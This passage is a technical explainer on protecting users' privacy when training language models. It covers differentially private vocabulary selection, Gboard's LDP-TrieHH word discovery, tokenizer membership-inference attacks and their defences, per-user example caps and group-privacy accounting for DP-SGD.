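A word that only one person submitted is harder to hide, because without that person there is no count to add noise to. If such a word gets onto the list, it proves that the person took part. Its true count is 1, so it passes the threshold only if the noise exceeds T − 1, which happens with probability ½e^(−(T−1)ε/m). The user may have up to m such words, so the probability that any of them gets through is at most m times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for T gives

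T = 1 + (m/ε) · ln(m/2δ).

Gopi, Gulhane and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private Set Union*, prove a slightly tighter version of the same bound.

With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and one word per user, the threshold T is about 23. The steepest permissible slope passes one half at almost exactly this count, so the Laplace method wastes very little when m = 1. With 60 words per user, T is about 1,587. The per-user limit appears twice in the formula, once because each count needs 60 times as much noise and once, inside the logarithm, because any of a user's 60 words could expose something.

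The per-user limit therefore also determines which words can enter the model's vocabulary. With four million users, a threshold of 1,587 means that about one person in 2,500 must submit a word, and common words easily meet that requirement. For a language with only 50,000 users, the same threshold requires about 3% of them to submit the word. A lower m would reduce the threshold, but each person could then submit only a few words, most of which would already be well above it.

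Gopi and colleagues measured this trade-off on posts by 223,388 Reddit users at ε = 3. The table shows how many words each method released.

| Method | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 50 | m = 100 | m = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counts, Laplace noise | 4,484 | 3,666 | 2,199 | 1,502 | 647 |
| Plain counts, Gaussian noise | 3,179 | 6,616 | 6,998 | 6,470 | 4,813 |
| Weighted counts, Gaussian noise | 3,194 | 6,591 | 8,570 | 8,904 | 8,936 |
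| Policy Gaussian | 3,169 | 11,010 | 16,181 | 16,954 | 17,022 |

With plain counts and Laplace noise, every increase in the per-user limit shortened the word list. Gaussian noise works better with a high limit because its size depends on the Euclidean length of a user's contribution, which is √m for m words, rather than on the total, which is m.

Weighting improves on this by using the full allowance of people who submit few words. About 93% of the users had no more than 100 different words, so under a limit of 100 most of them did not use all of their allowance. With weights, a user who submits four words can add more to each than someone who submits a hundred, provided that everyone's contribution has the same length.

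Policy Gaussian, the method that Gopi and colleagues introduced, also avoids wasting weight on words like *the* that don't need it. The server goes through the users in random order. Each user adds the most weight to the words furthest below a cutoff, set slightly above the threshold, and none to words that have reached the cutoff. This creates a risk, because one person's contribution now changes what later users add. If each user instead gave all their weight to whichever of their words was closest to the threshold, one extra person could change which of two nearly level words was ahead, and thousands of later users would then add their weight to a different word. Gopi and colleagues showed that their rule prevents this. Each user moves the weights in a straight line towards a fixed point, by a limited distance, and two sets of weights that start close together never move further apart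 under such steps.

They set δ = e⁻¹⁰, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is ten times 1/n for this number of users. A δ well below 1/n would raise the thresholds and shorten every list in the table. At the δ they chose, Policy Gaussian with m = 100 released more words than a plain rule of listing every word used by at least 18 users, which would list 16,612.

Going through users one at a time is slow on very large datasets, and most later work tries to get the same benefit from computations that many machines can share. *DP-SIPS* (Swanberg, Desfontaines and Haney, 2023) runs the weighted method several times. The first pass uses a tiny part of the privacy budget to find the most common words. The server then removes these from everyone's submissions, so each user can put more weight on the remaining words in later passes. *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (Chen, Cohen-Addad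 and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the server returns surplus weight from the common words to the users who supplied it, and the users shift some of it to their other words. This needs no more noise and no higher threshold than the basic weighted method, and it worked on datasets with up to 800 billion user-item pairs.

The newest improvement replaces the added noise. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (Harrison and Manurangsi, 2026) computes the highest probability of release that the privacy condition allows for each count, as in the slope described above, but uses a form of DP that gives a tighter bound on total privacy loss over many words. Harrison and Manurangsi proved that the result is optimal when each user submits one word, and that for two or more words there are settings in which no method is best for every dataset. A version for weighted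 counts can replace the Gaussian noise in earlier methods, and it lengthened the lists from Policy Gaussian and from a two-round version of the 2025 method. However, the method releases only the words, and a company that wants to rank them and keep the top 10,000 also needs the counts. The paper shows that any method that provides counts by adding noise to them gives a weaker result.

Anyone who builds such a list should choose the per-user limit m beforehand or account for the privacy loss from choosing it. Gopi and colleagues point out that trying several limits on the users' data and keeping the longest list raises the true ε. They suggest choosing m from prior knowledge, or by using a small sample of users' data that the company then discards. The ε for building the list also adds to the ε for training the model.

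Even a correctly built list can contain words that somebody wants kept secret. If 5,000 employees of one firm type the code name of an unannounced product, the name passes any of these thresholds. DP hides only whether any particular employee typed it, so someone at the company training the model still has to read the list before it ships.

### Letting phones vote one letter at a time

Private selection as described so far requires a server that reads users' words before adding noise. A keyboard company may not want such a server. Google first tried to solve this with SecAggIBLT, in which each phone stores its unlisted words in a special lookup table and secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of all the tables. The sum hides who typed each word but not the words themselves, so an employee could look up rare ones, such as credit card numbers, before the server adds noise.

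Sun and Sun describe the method that Google developed next, LDP-TrieHH. The first three letters stand for local differential privacy, in which each phone adds noise to its own report, so that the report is already protected when it leaves the phone. A trie is a tree of prefixes, and HH stands for "heavy hitters", the usual name for frequent items. The server builds up frequent words one character at a time:

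1. *Ask.* The server picks 500,000 phones that have not taken part before and sends them a list of up to 10,000 common prefixes, such as *COV*.
2. *Match.* Each phone looks for unlisted words that begin with one of these prefixes and cuts them off after the next character. Someone who typed *COVID-19* contributes only *COVI*. A phone can contribute up to 60 words from the past 60 days.
3. *Randomise.* For each contribution, the phone reports a random set of possible prefixes, which may or may not contain the true one.
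4. *Count.* The server adds up the reports and keeps the 10,000 prefixes with the most votes. If one of them ends with the symbol for the end of a word, the server adds the word to its results.
5. *Repeat.* A new group of 500,000 phones votes on the next character, up to a length of 15.

Google ran the whole procedure twice for American English, asking only for new words the second time. With 15 steps per pass, this took 15 million phones.

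The design protects *kestrel74vq* in several ways. Many people may type unlisted words that begin with *kes*, but very few type one that begins with *kestrel7*, so that prefix should drop off the server's list. The phone then has nothing to report about *kestrel74vq*. According to *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard*, a word with fewer than 45 contributions has at most a 5% chance of appearing in the results.

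The guarantee for a single report is much weaker, with ε = 10 per word. With 10,000 prefixes and 100 possible next characters, there are a million candidates. By the mechanism's formulas, the phone reports 46 of them, and this set includes the true one about half the time. Someone who intercepted the report could easily rule out many of the 46 because they end in an unlikely character.

Privacy is stronger once the server has added up the reports and deleted the originals, because each contribution is then hidden among those of many other phones. The guarantee for the final list is ε = 0.315 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. It protects one word, whereas the ε = 1 in the threshold calculation above protects everything a user submitted. For 60 words together, the standard rule for groups gives ε = 60 × 0.315 = 18.9 and a δ of about 0.04, which is too weak to be meaningful. A direct analysis might give a better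 figure. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* lists user-level DP as future work.

The method found words that account for 16.8% of the unlisted words Americans type in English, and Sun and Sun report 17.5% for Indonesian. The English words it found include *dragonborn*, *afternoonish*, *srry*, *yayyy*, lower-case place names such as *georgetown*, and Spanish words such as *tiene*. In earlier trials, the method recovered between 77% and 92% of typed instances, but Google was searching for rare words already on its list, to avoid learning anything sensitive while the settings were still uncertain. Unlisted words include many more spellings that hardly anyone shares, and any private method has to miss most of these.

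Some of the lost coverage was avoidable. When a phone has more than 60 eligible words, it can report either the 60 its owner types most or a random 60. Choosing at random raised coverage in the trials from 77.1% to 83.1%, and a second pass with half as many phones per step raised it to 92.1%. The production run used two passes but still had phones report their most-typed words.

Local noise also removes much of the benefit of using users' data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared their remedy with an older method of this type, in which each user contributed three words with a local ε of 8. Its tokenizer gave a perplexity of 274.2 on Reddit, only slightly better than the 276.5 with Wikipedia. On Stack Overflow it gave 115.9, about halfway between the public tokenizer and the one built from users' posts.

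LDP-TrieHH needs millions of phones to overcome the noise it adds, which rules out most languages. In April 2024, Sun and Sun reported that Google had started experimenting with word discovery inside trusted execution environments, using a system still in development. With this hardware, individual phones don't need to add noise. A program running inside the environment counts whole words and adds noise once, to the totals, so it can use the more efficient selection methods without giving employees access to the words.

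### What a tokenizer reveals about its training text

The tokenizers of large language models are also vocabularies, and most developers build them without any of these precautions. BPE in effect applies a count threshold without noise, where the threshold is the frequency of the last token added. It counts occurrences rather than people, so one person can get a string into the vocabulary by repeating it often enough.

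Many companies publish their tokenizers so that customers can check how many tokens they pay for. Tong and colleagues asked whether an attacker could use a published tokenizer to tell which datasets it was trained on. They took 1.7 million web pages from 4,133 websites, trained tokenizers on a random half of the sites, and tried to work out which half it was. Their best attack has three steps:

1. The attacker trains 96 tokenizers of their own on similar text, some with the website in question and some without it.
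2. Comparing these tokenizers, the attacker picks out the tokens that appear only when the website is included.
3. The attacker checks how many of these tokens are in the published vocabulary.

The attack's AUC rose from 0.693 with a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens to 0.771 with 200,000, where 0.5 is random guessing. At the larger size, it correctly identified 34.6% of the training websites while misidentifying 1% of the others. Websites with 800 to 1,200 pages were easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.882. The order in which the tokenizer learned its tokens revealed nothing useful.

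*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) describes an attack that measures how much of a website's text consists of rare tokens. A common string enters the vocabulary with or without any particular website, but a rare string that one website uses heavily probably passed the threshold for inclusion because of that website. On the same benchmark, the attack reached an AUC of 0.750 with 80,000 tokens and 0.875 with 200,000, using at most 20 tokenizers of the attacker's own.

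These results are for whole websites, which averaged about 400 pages each, so they don't show that an attacker can pick out an ordinary user. But when Tong and colleagues planted an invented five-letter string 40 times in a single document, their attacks detected such documents without error. A person who signs every post with an unusual username may be similarly detectable.

Both teams tested defences. Jain and colleagues let the attacker know which defence was in use and adapt to it. This is the fairer test because a company can't count on keeping its defence secret.

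| Defence | Vocabulary | AUC of best adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Remove tokens with fewer than 64 occurrences | 200,000 | 0.761 |
| Remove tokens with fewer than 256 occurrences | 200,000 | 0.591 |
| Remove tokens distinctive of training websites | 200,000 | 0.694 |
| Choose merges partly at random | 200,000 | 0.710–0.712 |
| Limit each website's contribution | 12,000 | 0.523 |
| Limit each website's contribution | 200,000 | 0.725 |

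Removing rare tokens works only when it deletes much of the vocabulary. Requiring at least 256 occurrences brought the attack close to random guessing but deleted about 115,000 of the 200,000 tokens. Removing the tokens that revealed particular websites held the original attack to 0.548, but text from those websites then broke into unusually many small pieces, and an attack that looked for this reached 0.694.

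Random merging, which borrows an idea from DP, picks a pair at each step with a probability that rises with the pair's count, instead of always taking the most frequent pair. Tong and colleagues, who proposed it, don't claim that it satisfies DP, because one website can contribute many copies of the same pair. In their tests, it protected websites only with a large loss of efficiency. In tests by Jain and colleagues, the amount of randomness made almost no difference to the attack.

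The limit on each website's contribution addresses the fault in BPE's counting, since no website can push a string over the threshold by repetition alone. With 12,000 tokens, the attack did little better than guessing. It is unclear how much of this is due to the limit, because a string has to be very common to enter so small a vocabulary, and there is no figure for an unprotected tokenizer of the same size. With 200,000 tokens, the threshold is so low that a single website's limited contribution can still determine whether a string is included. The limit evidently helps at that size, since the attack scored 0.725, well below the 0.875 without a defence, but by itself it is another version of the 50-user rule.

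Neither team tested a limit together with noise, and DP requires both. BPE can learn its merges from a table of word counts, so a company could limit each user's words, add noise to the counts, drop words below the threshold and train the tokenizer on the rest. The tokenizer would then have the same guarantee as the table, however closely an attacker studied its rare tokens. If *Szymborowicz* were dropped, the tokenizer could still represent it using pieces learned from other words.

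## Capping the number of examples per user

A word list limits which words reach the model, but not how much of the training text comes from one person. An example cap does that. The pipeline applies it before training:

1. *Attribute.* Label every training example with the user who supplied it.
2. *Select.* Keep everything from users with k examples or fewer, and a random k from everyone else.
3. *Discard or rotate.* Delete the surplus, or draw a fresh k from each heavy user for every pass through the data.

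The selection should be random because a person's latest k messages may all come from one conversation. If examples arrive as a stream, the pipeline must also track which users have reached the cap. *Keeping a Secret Requires a Good Memory* (2026) links the memory that private algorithms need to this tracking, which grows with the number of users who have reached the cap.

The cap must count examples as the training algorithm receives them. Pipelines for large models often join short texts into long sequences and cut them at a fixed length. If this happens after the cap is applied, a user's 50 messages can become more than 50 examples, and one example can contain text from several people. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend turning off this packing when fine-tuning with standard DP software.

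Suppose 999 people each supply 20 messages and one person supplies 5,000. Without a cap, the heavy user provides 5,000 of 24,980 messages, or 20% of the data. With a cap of 50, that share falls to 50 of 20,030, or about 0.25%. A cap of 20 would give everyone an equal share of 0.1%. A cap of 5 would also keep the shares equal, but it would discard 80% of the original data.

The cap stops a few heavy users from dominating the model, and it reduces how often a secret that one person keeps repeating appears in the training data. The idea is older than Gboard's use of DP. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes limiting the information drawn from any small set of users as one of the precautions for Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence.

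### Secrets that one person repeats

Suppose the heavy user typed the alarm password *lemon orbit carpet thursday violin* in 100 of the 5,000 messages. A random sample of 50 of the 5,000 messages would contain one copy on average, and there is a 36% chance that it would contain none.

How much this reduction helps depends on how strongly repetition affects memorisation. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured this effect for e-mail addresses and phone numbers. They fine-tuned four small language models on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 planted secrets, each appearing one to 50 times. They then gave each model the text before a secret and checked whether it produced the secret. The table shows the share of secrets they recovered when training had no privacy protection.

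| Model | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

Each column contains different secrets, so some of the rise could be due to the choice of secrets. To check, Noor and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 secrets at every frequency. The recovery rate again rose, from 0% at one copy to 90% at ten and 98% at 50.

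Models also memorise repeated text during their original training, though the effect varies by model. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested whether open models would continue passages from their own training data word for word. For two of the models, the rate rose from under 1% for passages that occurred once to at least 45% for passages that occurred ten times or more, although the second group had only 26 passages. For a third model, OLMo 3, the rate rose only from 0.2% to 2.8%.

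A per-user cap limits repetition that deleting exact duplicates would miss, because people tend to type the same secret in different sentences and a cap counts every message, however similar. Near-duplicates contribute to memorisation at about 0.8 times the rate of exact ones, according to the summary of earlier research in *Merlin* (2026).

Capping can slightly increase memorisation of the remaining examples because it shrinks the dataset. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted the same texts in training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and found that models memorised them better from the smaller set. They conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training set. In the example above, the cap of 50 shrinks the dataset by a fifth, so each remaining message makes up a 25% larger share of it. This is one reason not to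 set k lower than necessary.

### Secrets that a cap does not protect

If the heavy user ends every message with the password, all 50 messages kept under the cap contain it. In the tests by Noor and colleagues, 50 copies were enough to recover between 46% and 100% of secrets. A cap of 50 therefore gives this person little protection, and a cap of five would give much more.

A cap does not protect a secret that someone typed once, either. It may happen to discard the message, but most people are below the cap, so all of their messages are kept. The risk from a single copy depends on how the company trains the model. It looks very small in the first column of the table, but when Noor and colleagues instead chose the training settings that gave each model the best accuracy, they recovered between 0.3% and 30% of the secrets that appeared once.

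Rotating the selection means the model trains on more of a heavy user's secrets, but on each one less often. With a fixed selection of 50 from 5,000 messages, a secret typed once has a 1% chance of being included, but if it is, the model trains on it in every pass. With a fresh selection for each of ten passes, the chance that the model trains on it rises to nearly 10%, but if it does, it is almost always in just one pass.

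A cap does not protect a secret that many accounts share, such as an office door code, because each account has its own allowance. DP has the same weakness. In the 2020 test, Ramaswamy and colleagues could not extract any of the nine planted phrases that were on a single device, even when the device held nothing else. They extracted all six phrases that sixteen devices shared and repeated at least 14 times each.

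### How a cap differs from clipping

Clipping limits how far an update can move the model, while a cap limits how many examples each user contributes to training. A pipeline may need both, depending on what it clips.

Gboard's differential privacy proof doesn't need a cap on examples per user, because each device clips its whole update. If all phones join training equally often, the heavy user's phone supplies about one update in 1,000.

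The cap still saves time on the device. The 2020 deployment trained on batches of 50 examples, so one pass over 5,000 messages would take 100 training steps, while one pass over 50 takes one.

Capping examples per user may also improve accuracy. Without a cap, an update from 100 steps on one person's messages may mostly reflect that person's habits, and clipping shortens the update without changing its direction. But a cap can also hurt accuracy because, as Ponomareva and colleagues warn, people who supply more data may also supply better data.

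In this setting, the cap probably adds little protection against memorisation. If the examples are chosen at random, a secret appears in about the same proportion of them as of all the user's messages. The cap also doesn't necessarily shorten the update, because clipping already shortens most updates to the same length. The 2020 test with planted phrases doesn't show whether the cap helps, because every test device held 200 sentences.

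McMahan and colleagues use the term "per-user example cap" slightly differently, for a limit on the weight of a user's update in the average. With a cap of k, a user with n examples gets weight n/k, up to a maximum of 1. If k = 50, the people with 20 messages each get a weight of 0.4 and the heavy user gets 1. The heavy user's share of the total weight is then 1/400.6, or about 0.25%, the same as with the ordinary cap, but this method doesn't delete any messages. The proof does require this limit, because if the server clipped each update to length C and then multiplied it by the user's number of messages, the heavy user could contribute 5,000C.

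Most software for training in a data centre clips each example separately. If all of the heavy user's messages landed in one batch, they could again contribute up to 5,000C, while the noise is only large enough to hide a contribution of C. A cap of 50 reduces the maximum to 50C, and the privacy accounting can then allow for a group of 50. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) describes this route to user-level DP and an alternative that averages each user's examples before clipping. Capping works with existing software. The averaging method can be proved private without a cap, but Ponomareva and colleagues note that it requires changes to how the pipeline loads, samples and clips data.

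Noor and colleagues found that per-example clipping alone does not reliably protect repeated secrets. In one set of runs, they clipped each example but added no noise. For Llama-3.2-1B, this cut the recovery rate at ten copies from 64.4% to 2.2%, but they still recovered every secret at 50 copies. For Gemma-3-1B, clipping raised the recovery rate at 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%.

When they added noise as well, at ε = 5, they recovered none of the secrets from any of the models. This is an experimental result, not a guarantee, because their ε covers a single example. For 50 copies, the simple group rule gives ε = 250, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee. The noise also reduced accuracy. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 81% with clipping alone to 47% with noise added, where guessing among the three answers would score about 33%.

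### Deciding who counts as one user

A cap limits a person's contribution only if the pipeline links that person's examples to them. Most pipelines use a stand-in for the person, such as a device or an account.

Someone with three devices or accounts has three allowances and can contribute 3k examples, so an ε calculated for k examples is too low for that person.

Shared devices cause the opposite error. If a family shares a tablet, the pipeline treats them as one user and keeps k examples from all of them together. The data then represents each person less well, but their privacy isn't weakened, because a guarantee that covers everything typed on the tablet also covers what each person typed.

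When a company isn't sure whether two accounts belong to the same person, it is safer to treat them as one. However, finding out which accounts belong together may require collecting identifying information that the company would otherwise not need. Ponomareva and colleagues acknowledge that recognising the same user across records is sometimes technically impossible, and they want companies to document such compromises and publish them with the result.

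### Messages that belong to several people

So far each example has had one owner, which is still a common assumption in research. *Hybrid-PDP* (2026), for instance, leaves joint ownership for future work. But an e-mail can contain private information about its recipients as well as its sender. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an e-mail in which Alice tells Bob she hopes he is recovering well from surgery. If the pipeline attributes the e-mail to Alice alone, it doesn't count toward Bob's cap, and his privacy guarantee doesn't cover it.

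One proposal is to attribute each e-mail to its sender and all of its recipients. Its privacy definition, fixed-graph DP, compares two datasets that have the same senders and recipients for every e-mail and differ only in the text of one person's e-mails. The trained model should be nearly the same even if someone replaced the text of every e-mail that Bob sent or received. The definition protects what people wrote, but not who e-mailed whom.

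The usual definition, under which a person is removed entirely, is much harder to satisfy. If Bob were removed from the dataset, his e-mails would no longer use up his correspondents' allowances. The pipeline might then select other e-mails instead, which would use up other people's allowances, and so on. Ganesh and colleagues think an attacker is quite unlikely to be able to exploit this difference on realistic data, but they leave the question open.

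Whichever definition a company uses, the guarantee covers only the people to whom the pipeline attributes a message. When two friends write to each other that *Dan's biopsy came back positive*, the message counts towards their caps but not towards Dan's. A reply that quotes an earlier e-mail raises a similar problem, because the author of the quoted text may not be a recipient.

With several owners per message, people can no longer choose their k examples independently. An e-mail may be within Alice's allowance but over Bob's. Finding the largest selection that respects everyone's cap is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Ganesh and colleagues use a simple greedy method instead:

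1. Sort the examples by number of owners, fewest first.
2. Go through the list once, keeping each example unless one of its owners already has k.

They illustrate the problem with five e-mails: Alice to Bob, Alice to Bob and Carol, Bob to Dave, Carol to Bob, and Dave to Carol. With k = 2, the greedy method starts with the e-mails that have two owners. It keeps Alice's e-mail to Bob and Bob's to Dave, which uses up Bob's allowance, so it skips Carol's to Bob. It then keeps Dave's to Carol and skips the e-mail with three owners, one of whom is Bob. No selection could keep more than three of the five, because Bob is an owner of four and only two of those can be kept.

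The selection of examples must not depend on what the messages say, because the privacy proof treats the selection as public information. A pipeline that picked the best-written e-mails would break this condition.

Ganesh and colleagues tested the method on 1.9 million abstracts of research papers, treating each paper's authors as its owners. At k = 2 it kept 370,019 abstracts, and the largest possible selection was 374,663. At k = 3 it kept 475,831 of a possible 482,128. Both are about 98.7% of the maximum, so a better selection method could add few abstracts. The cap itself excludes far more, since even the largest possible selection keeps only about a fifth of the abstracts at k = 2 and a quarter at k = 3.

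The greedy method also favours papers with few authors. To measure the effect of this bias, the researchers trained one small language model on the greedy selection and another on a random selection of the same size, with the same noise. The model trained on the greedy selection made worse predictions, by about as much as if they had divided ε by √2. Keeping more of the papers with many authors didn't help on the abstracts, because it left fewer examples and therefore required more noise.

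Filling unused allowances with repeat copies of abstracts already in the selection did improve the model on this dataset, at every ε tested from 4 to 64. On a simpler artificial task, copies helped only when ε was below about 1 or 2. The guarantee remains valid because every copy counts towards its owners' caps. But a secret someone typed once can then appear up to k times, so copying gives up some of the protection against repetition that the accounting doesn't include.

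The greedy method has to go through the examples one at a time, which is too slow for very large datasets. Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy*, describe a version that many machines can run in parallel, and Ponomareva and colleagues include it in their guide to private synthetic data. It works in rounds:

1. *Propose.* Each user who is still below the cap proposes as many examples as they have room for, starting with the highest-ranked.
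2. *Agree.* The program keeps an example only if all of its owners proposed it in the same round.
3. *Remove.* Once a user reaches the cap, the program drops all of that user's remaining examples, and the next round begins.

Here the users are database entries, and the program makes proposals for them. By default, it ranks all examples in one random order that every user shares. If each user had a different ranking, the owners of an example would rarely propose it at the same time.

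With the five e-mails ranked in the order listed above and k = 2, Alice and Bob both propose the first two in round one. Carol also proposes the second, so the program keeps both. Alice and Bob have now reached the cap, which rules out Bob's e-mail to Dave and Carol's e-mail to Bob. In round two, Carol and Dave agree on the last e-mail. The program again keeps three e-mails, this time including the one with three owners. Cohen-Addad and colleagues do not report how much data the method keeps in practice, so a company that adopts it should compare it with the greedy method on a sample small enough to run both.

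## How the cap on examples changes the privacy guarantee

A company that trains in its own data centre holds all the users' text, so it can choose any example or user for any training step. This isn't possible when training on phones, which join only when they are available. The company can therefore sample at random and keep the sample secret, which lowers the provable ε. It must also decide whether to sample and clip examples or users, and this decision determines whether the example cap k enters the privacy calculation.

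Most of the research concerns fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on narrower data, such as its users' emails. Ganesh and Charles (2025) give two reasons for this in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*: DP may be too expensive for the full training of a large model, and fine-tuning is more likely to need private data.

### Two ways to sample and clip

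Both algorithms are versions of DP-SGD, which is gradient descent with clipping and noise. For each example, the program computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter so that the model predicts that example better.

Example sampling works as follows:

1. *Cap.* Before training, keep at most k examples from each user.
2. *Sample.* At each step, put each remaining example in the batch with probability p, independently of the others.
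3. *Clip.* Compute a gradient for each example in the batch and scale it down to length C if it is longer.
4. *Add noise.* Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to every parameter, where z is the noise multiplier, and divide by the expected batch size.
5. *Update.* Change the model accordingly.

User sampling clips later, after combining each person's examples:

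1. *Sample.* At each step, select each user with probability q, independently of the others.
2. *Average.* For each selected user, pick up to k examples at random and average their gradients.
3. *Clip.* Scale the average down to length C if it is longer.
4. *Add noise.* Add up the clipped averages, add noise with standard deviation zC, and divide by the expected number of users.
5. *Update.* Change the model accordingly.

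User sampling closely resembles DP-FedAvg, but each user supplies one averaged gradient instead of the result of several local training steps. Neither algorithm takes much extra time. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, timed both on three sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that each step took 4–9% longer than without differential privacy.

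### From one example to k examples

Standard accounting for example sampling gives an ε and δ that protect one example. To protect a user with k examples, one can remove the examples one at a time. Let P₀ be the probability that training produces a model in some set S when all k examples are present, P₁ the probability after removing one, and so on down to P_k, when none are left. Each removal obeys the definition of DP, so

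P₀ ≤ e^ε · P₁ + δ
≤ e^(2ε) · P₂ + e^ε · δ + δ
≤ …
≤ e^(kε) · P_k + δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

The bracket is a geometric series, which adds up to (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). A user with k examples therefore has a guarantee of

ε_user = kε and δ_user = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This conversion, known as group privacy, works for any DP algorithm. *Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Anonymized Histograms* (2021) states it in this form.

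With ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁸ and k = 10, the user's ε is 5. Since e⁵ ≈ 148.4 and e^0.5 ≈ 1.649, the user's δ is 10⁻⁸ × 147.4/0.649, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is 227 times the original δ. That is well below 1/n for a dataset of 20,000 users. For Gboard's four million users, it would be about nine times 1/n, too large for the guarantee to protect them.

Some software uses a looser version, δ_user = k · e^(kε) · δ, which gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ in this example. Vadhan (2017) notes in *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* that 1/(e^ε − 1) can replace the factor k. Ramaswamy and colleagues' figure of (16, 0.53) for sixteen users probably also comes from a looser version, because the geometric series gives a δ of about 0.05, which is still far too high.

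A company usually fixes the δ it wants for users and works backwards to the δ for one example, and the conversion then gives a much weaker guarantee. The δ for one example must be smaller than the target by the factor above. But for a given amount of noise, a smaller δ means a larger ε per example, which increases the factor and requires a still smaller δ. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) gives an example with 2,000 steps, p = 0.01, z = 1 and a target δ of 10⁻⁶. In this case, Google's TensorFlow Privacy software, which used the general conversion, reported an infinite ε for every k from 9 upwards, partly because it could not handle such small values of δ numerically.

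The true ε in that example is finite. The conversion overstates it because it uses only one pair of ε and δ, whereas any training run satisfies a whole curve of pairs, with a lower δ for each higher ε. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that the group guarantees derived from the full curve cannot be improved in general, and that a single pair doesn't contain enough information to derive them.

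### Counting the examples in a batch

The conversion also ignores how sampling works. A user with ten examples rarely has all ten in the same batch. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, build their privacy accounting on this fact, and prove that the resulting ε is the lowest possible for example sampling. The argument for one training step runs as follows:

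1. *Remove everybody else.* The other users' examples enter the batch with the same probabilities whether or not this user takes part. The proof can therefore assume that the attacker knows which of them are in the batch and subtracts their gradients.
2. *Count this user's examples.* The number j that land in the batch follows a binomial distribution, P(j) = (k choose j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(k−j).
3. *Bound their effect.* Each clipped gradient has length at most C, so together they move the sum by at most jC. They reach that limit only if they all point in the same direction.
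4. *Compare the two cases.* Measured in units of C, the attacker sees one of two distributions:

without the user: N(0, z²)
with the user: P(0) · N(0, z²) + P(1) · N(1, z²) + … + P(k) · N(k, z²).

Here N(m, z²) is a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation z. The second line is a mixture of Gaussians, each shifted by the number of the user's examples in the batch.

With k = 10 and p = 0.01, the batch contains none of the user's examples in 90.4% of steps, one in 9.1%, and two in 0.4%. Three or more appear in about one step in 9,000. The mixture is therefore much closer to plain noise than it would be if all ten examples appeared together.

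An accounting program then calculates how much more likely each possible result is under one distribution than the other, and combines this over all T steps. If P and Q are the two distributions for the whole run, the guarantee's δ for a chosen ε is the largest value of P(S) − e^ε · Q(S) over all sets of results S, with P and Q swapped if that gives a larger value. Google's open-source dp_accounting library can do this calculation from T, p, z and k, and can also search for the smallest z that meets a target.

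*Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) introduced these mixtures for a different training algorithm and suggested this use for them. Ganesh worked out the details and compared the two conversions for the 2,000-step example. With the mixture, ε grew almost in proportion to k, even for k around 50, but it grew exponentially with the general conversion. A batch contains kp of the user's examples on average, and under heavy noise the mixture is hard to distinguish from a single Gaussian shifted by that amount. The growth is nearly linear because this shift is proportional to k.

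Even when ε grows almost linearly with the number of examples a user contributes, a per-example ε of 0.5 becomes at least about 25 for a user with 50 examples. The company must add much more noise to bring it back down.

The proof that nobody can lower this ε assumes an attacker who sees the model after every step, but companies usually release only the final one. For very simple models, ε can be much lower if the attacker sees only the final model. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* reports a case with a linear loss and 128 training steps where it falls from 0.806 to 0.291. Language models are not linear, and Ganesh conjectures that the gain for such models is marginal or zero.

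The calculation also changes if every batch must contain exactly B examples, drawn at random each time. Adding one person's example to such a batch pushes out someone else's, so the sum can move by 2C instead of C. In Ganesh's experiments, this required roughly twice the noise multiplier for the same ε.

### Why k drops out when users are the unit of sampling

With user sampling, a selected user contributes one clipped average, whose length is at most C whether it combines one e-mail or 5,000. The two distributions to compare are

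without the user: N(0, z²)
with the user: (1 − q) · N(0, z²) + q · N(1, z²).

This is the formula for example sampling with k = 1. The guarantee depends on z, q and the number of steps, but not on how many examples the program averages. It doesn't require a permanent cap either, since the program can pick different examples each time it selects a user.

The choice of k still affects accuracy, for two reasons. One is that averaging can shorten a user's gradient. If the gradients of a person's k examples point in unrelated directions, their average is about √k times shorter than each of them. The company can then use a lower clipping bound C, which also lowers the noise. If the gradients all point the same way, averaging doesn't shorten them, so the extra examples don't reduce the noise.

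The other reason is the cost of computation. Suppose the company can afford B gradients per step. With k examples from each of M users, kM = B, so a larger k leaves room for fewer users. The noise on the average gradient has a standard deviation of

z_e · C_e / B with example sampling, and
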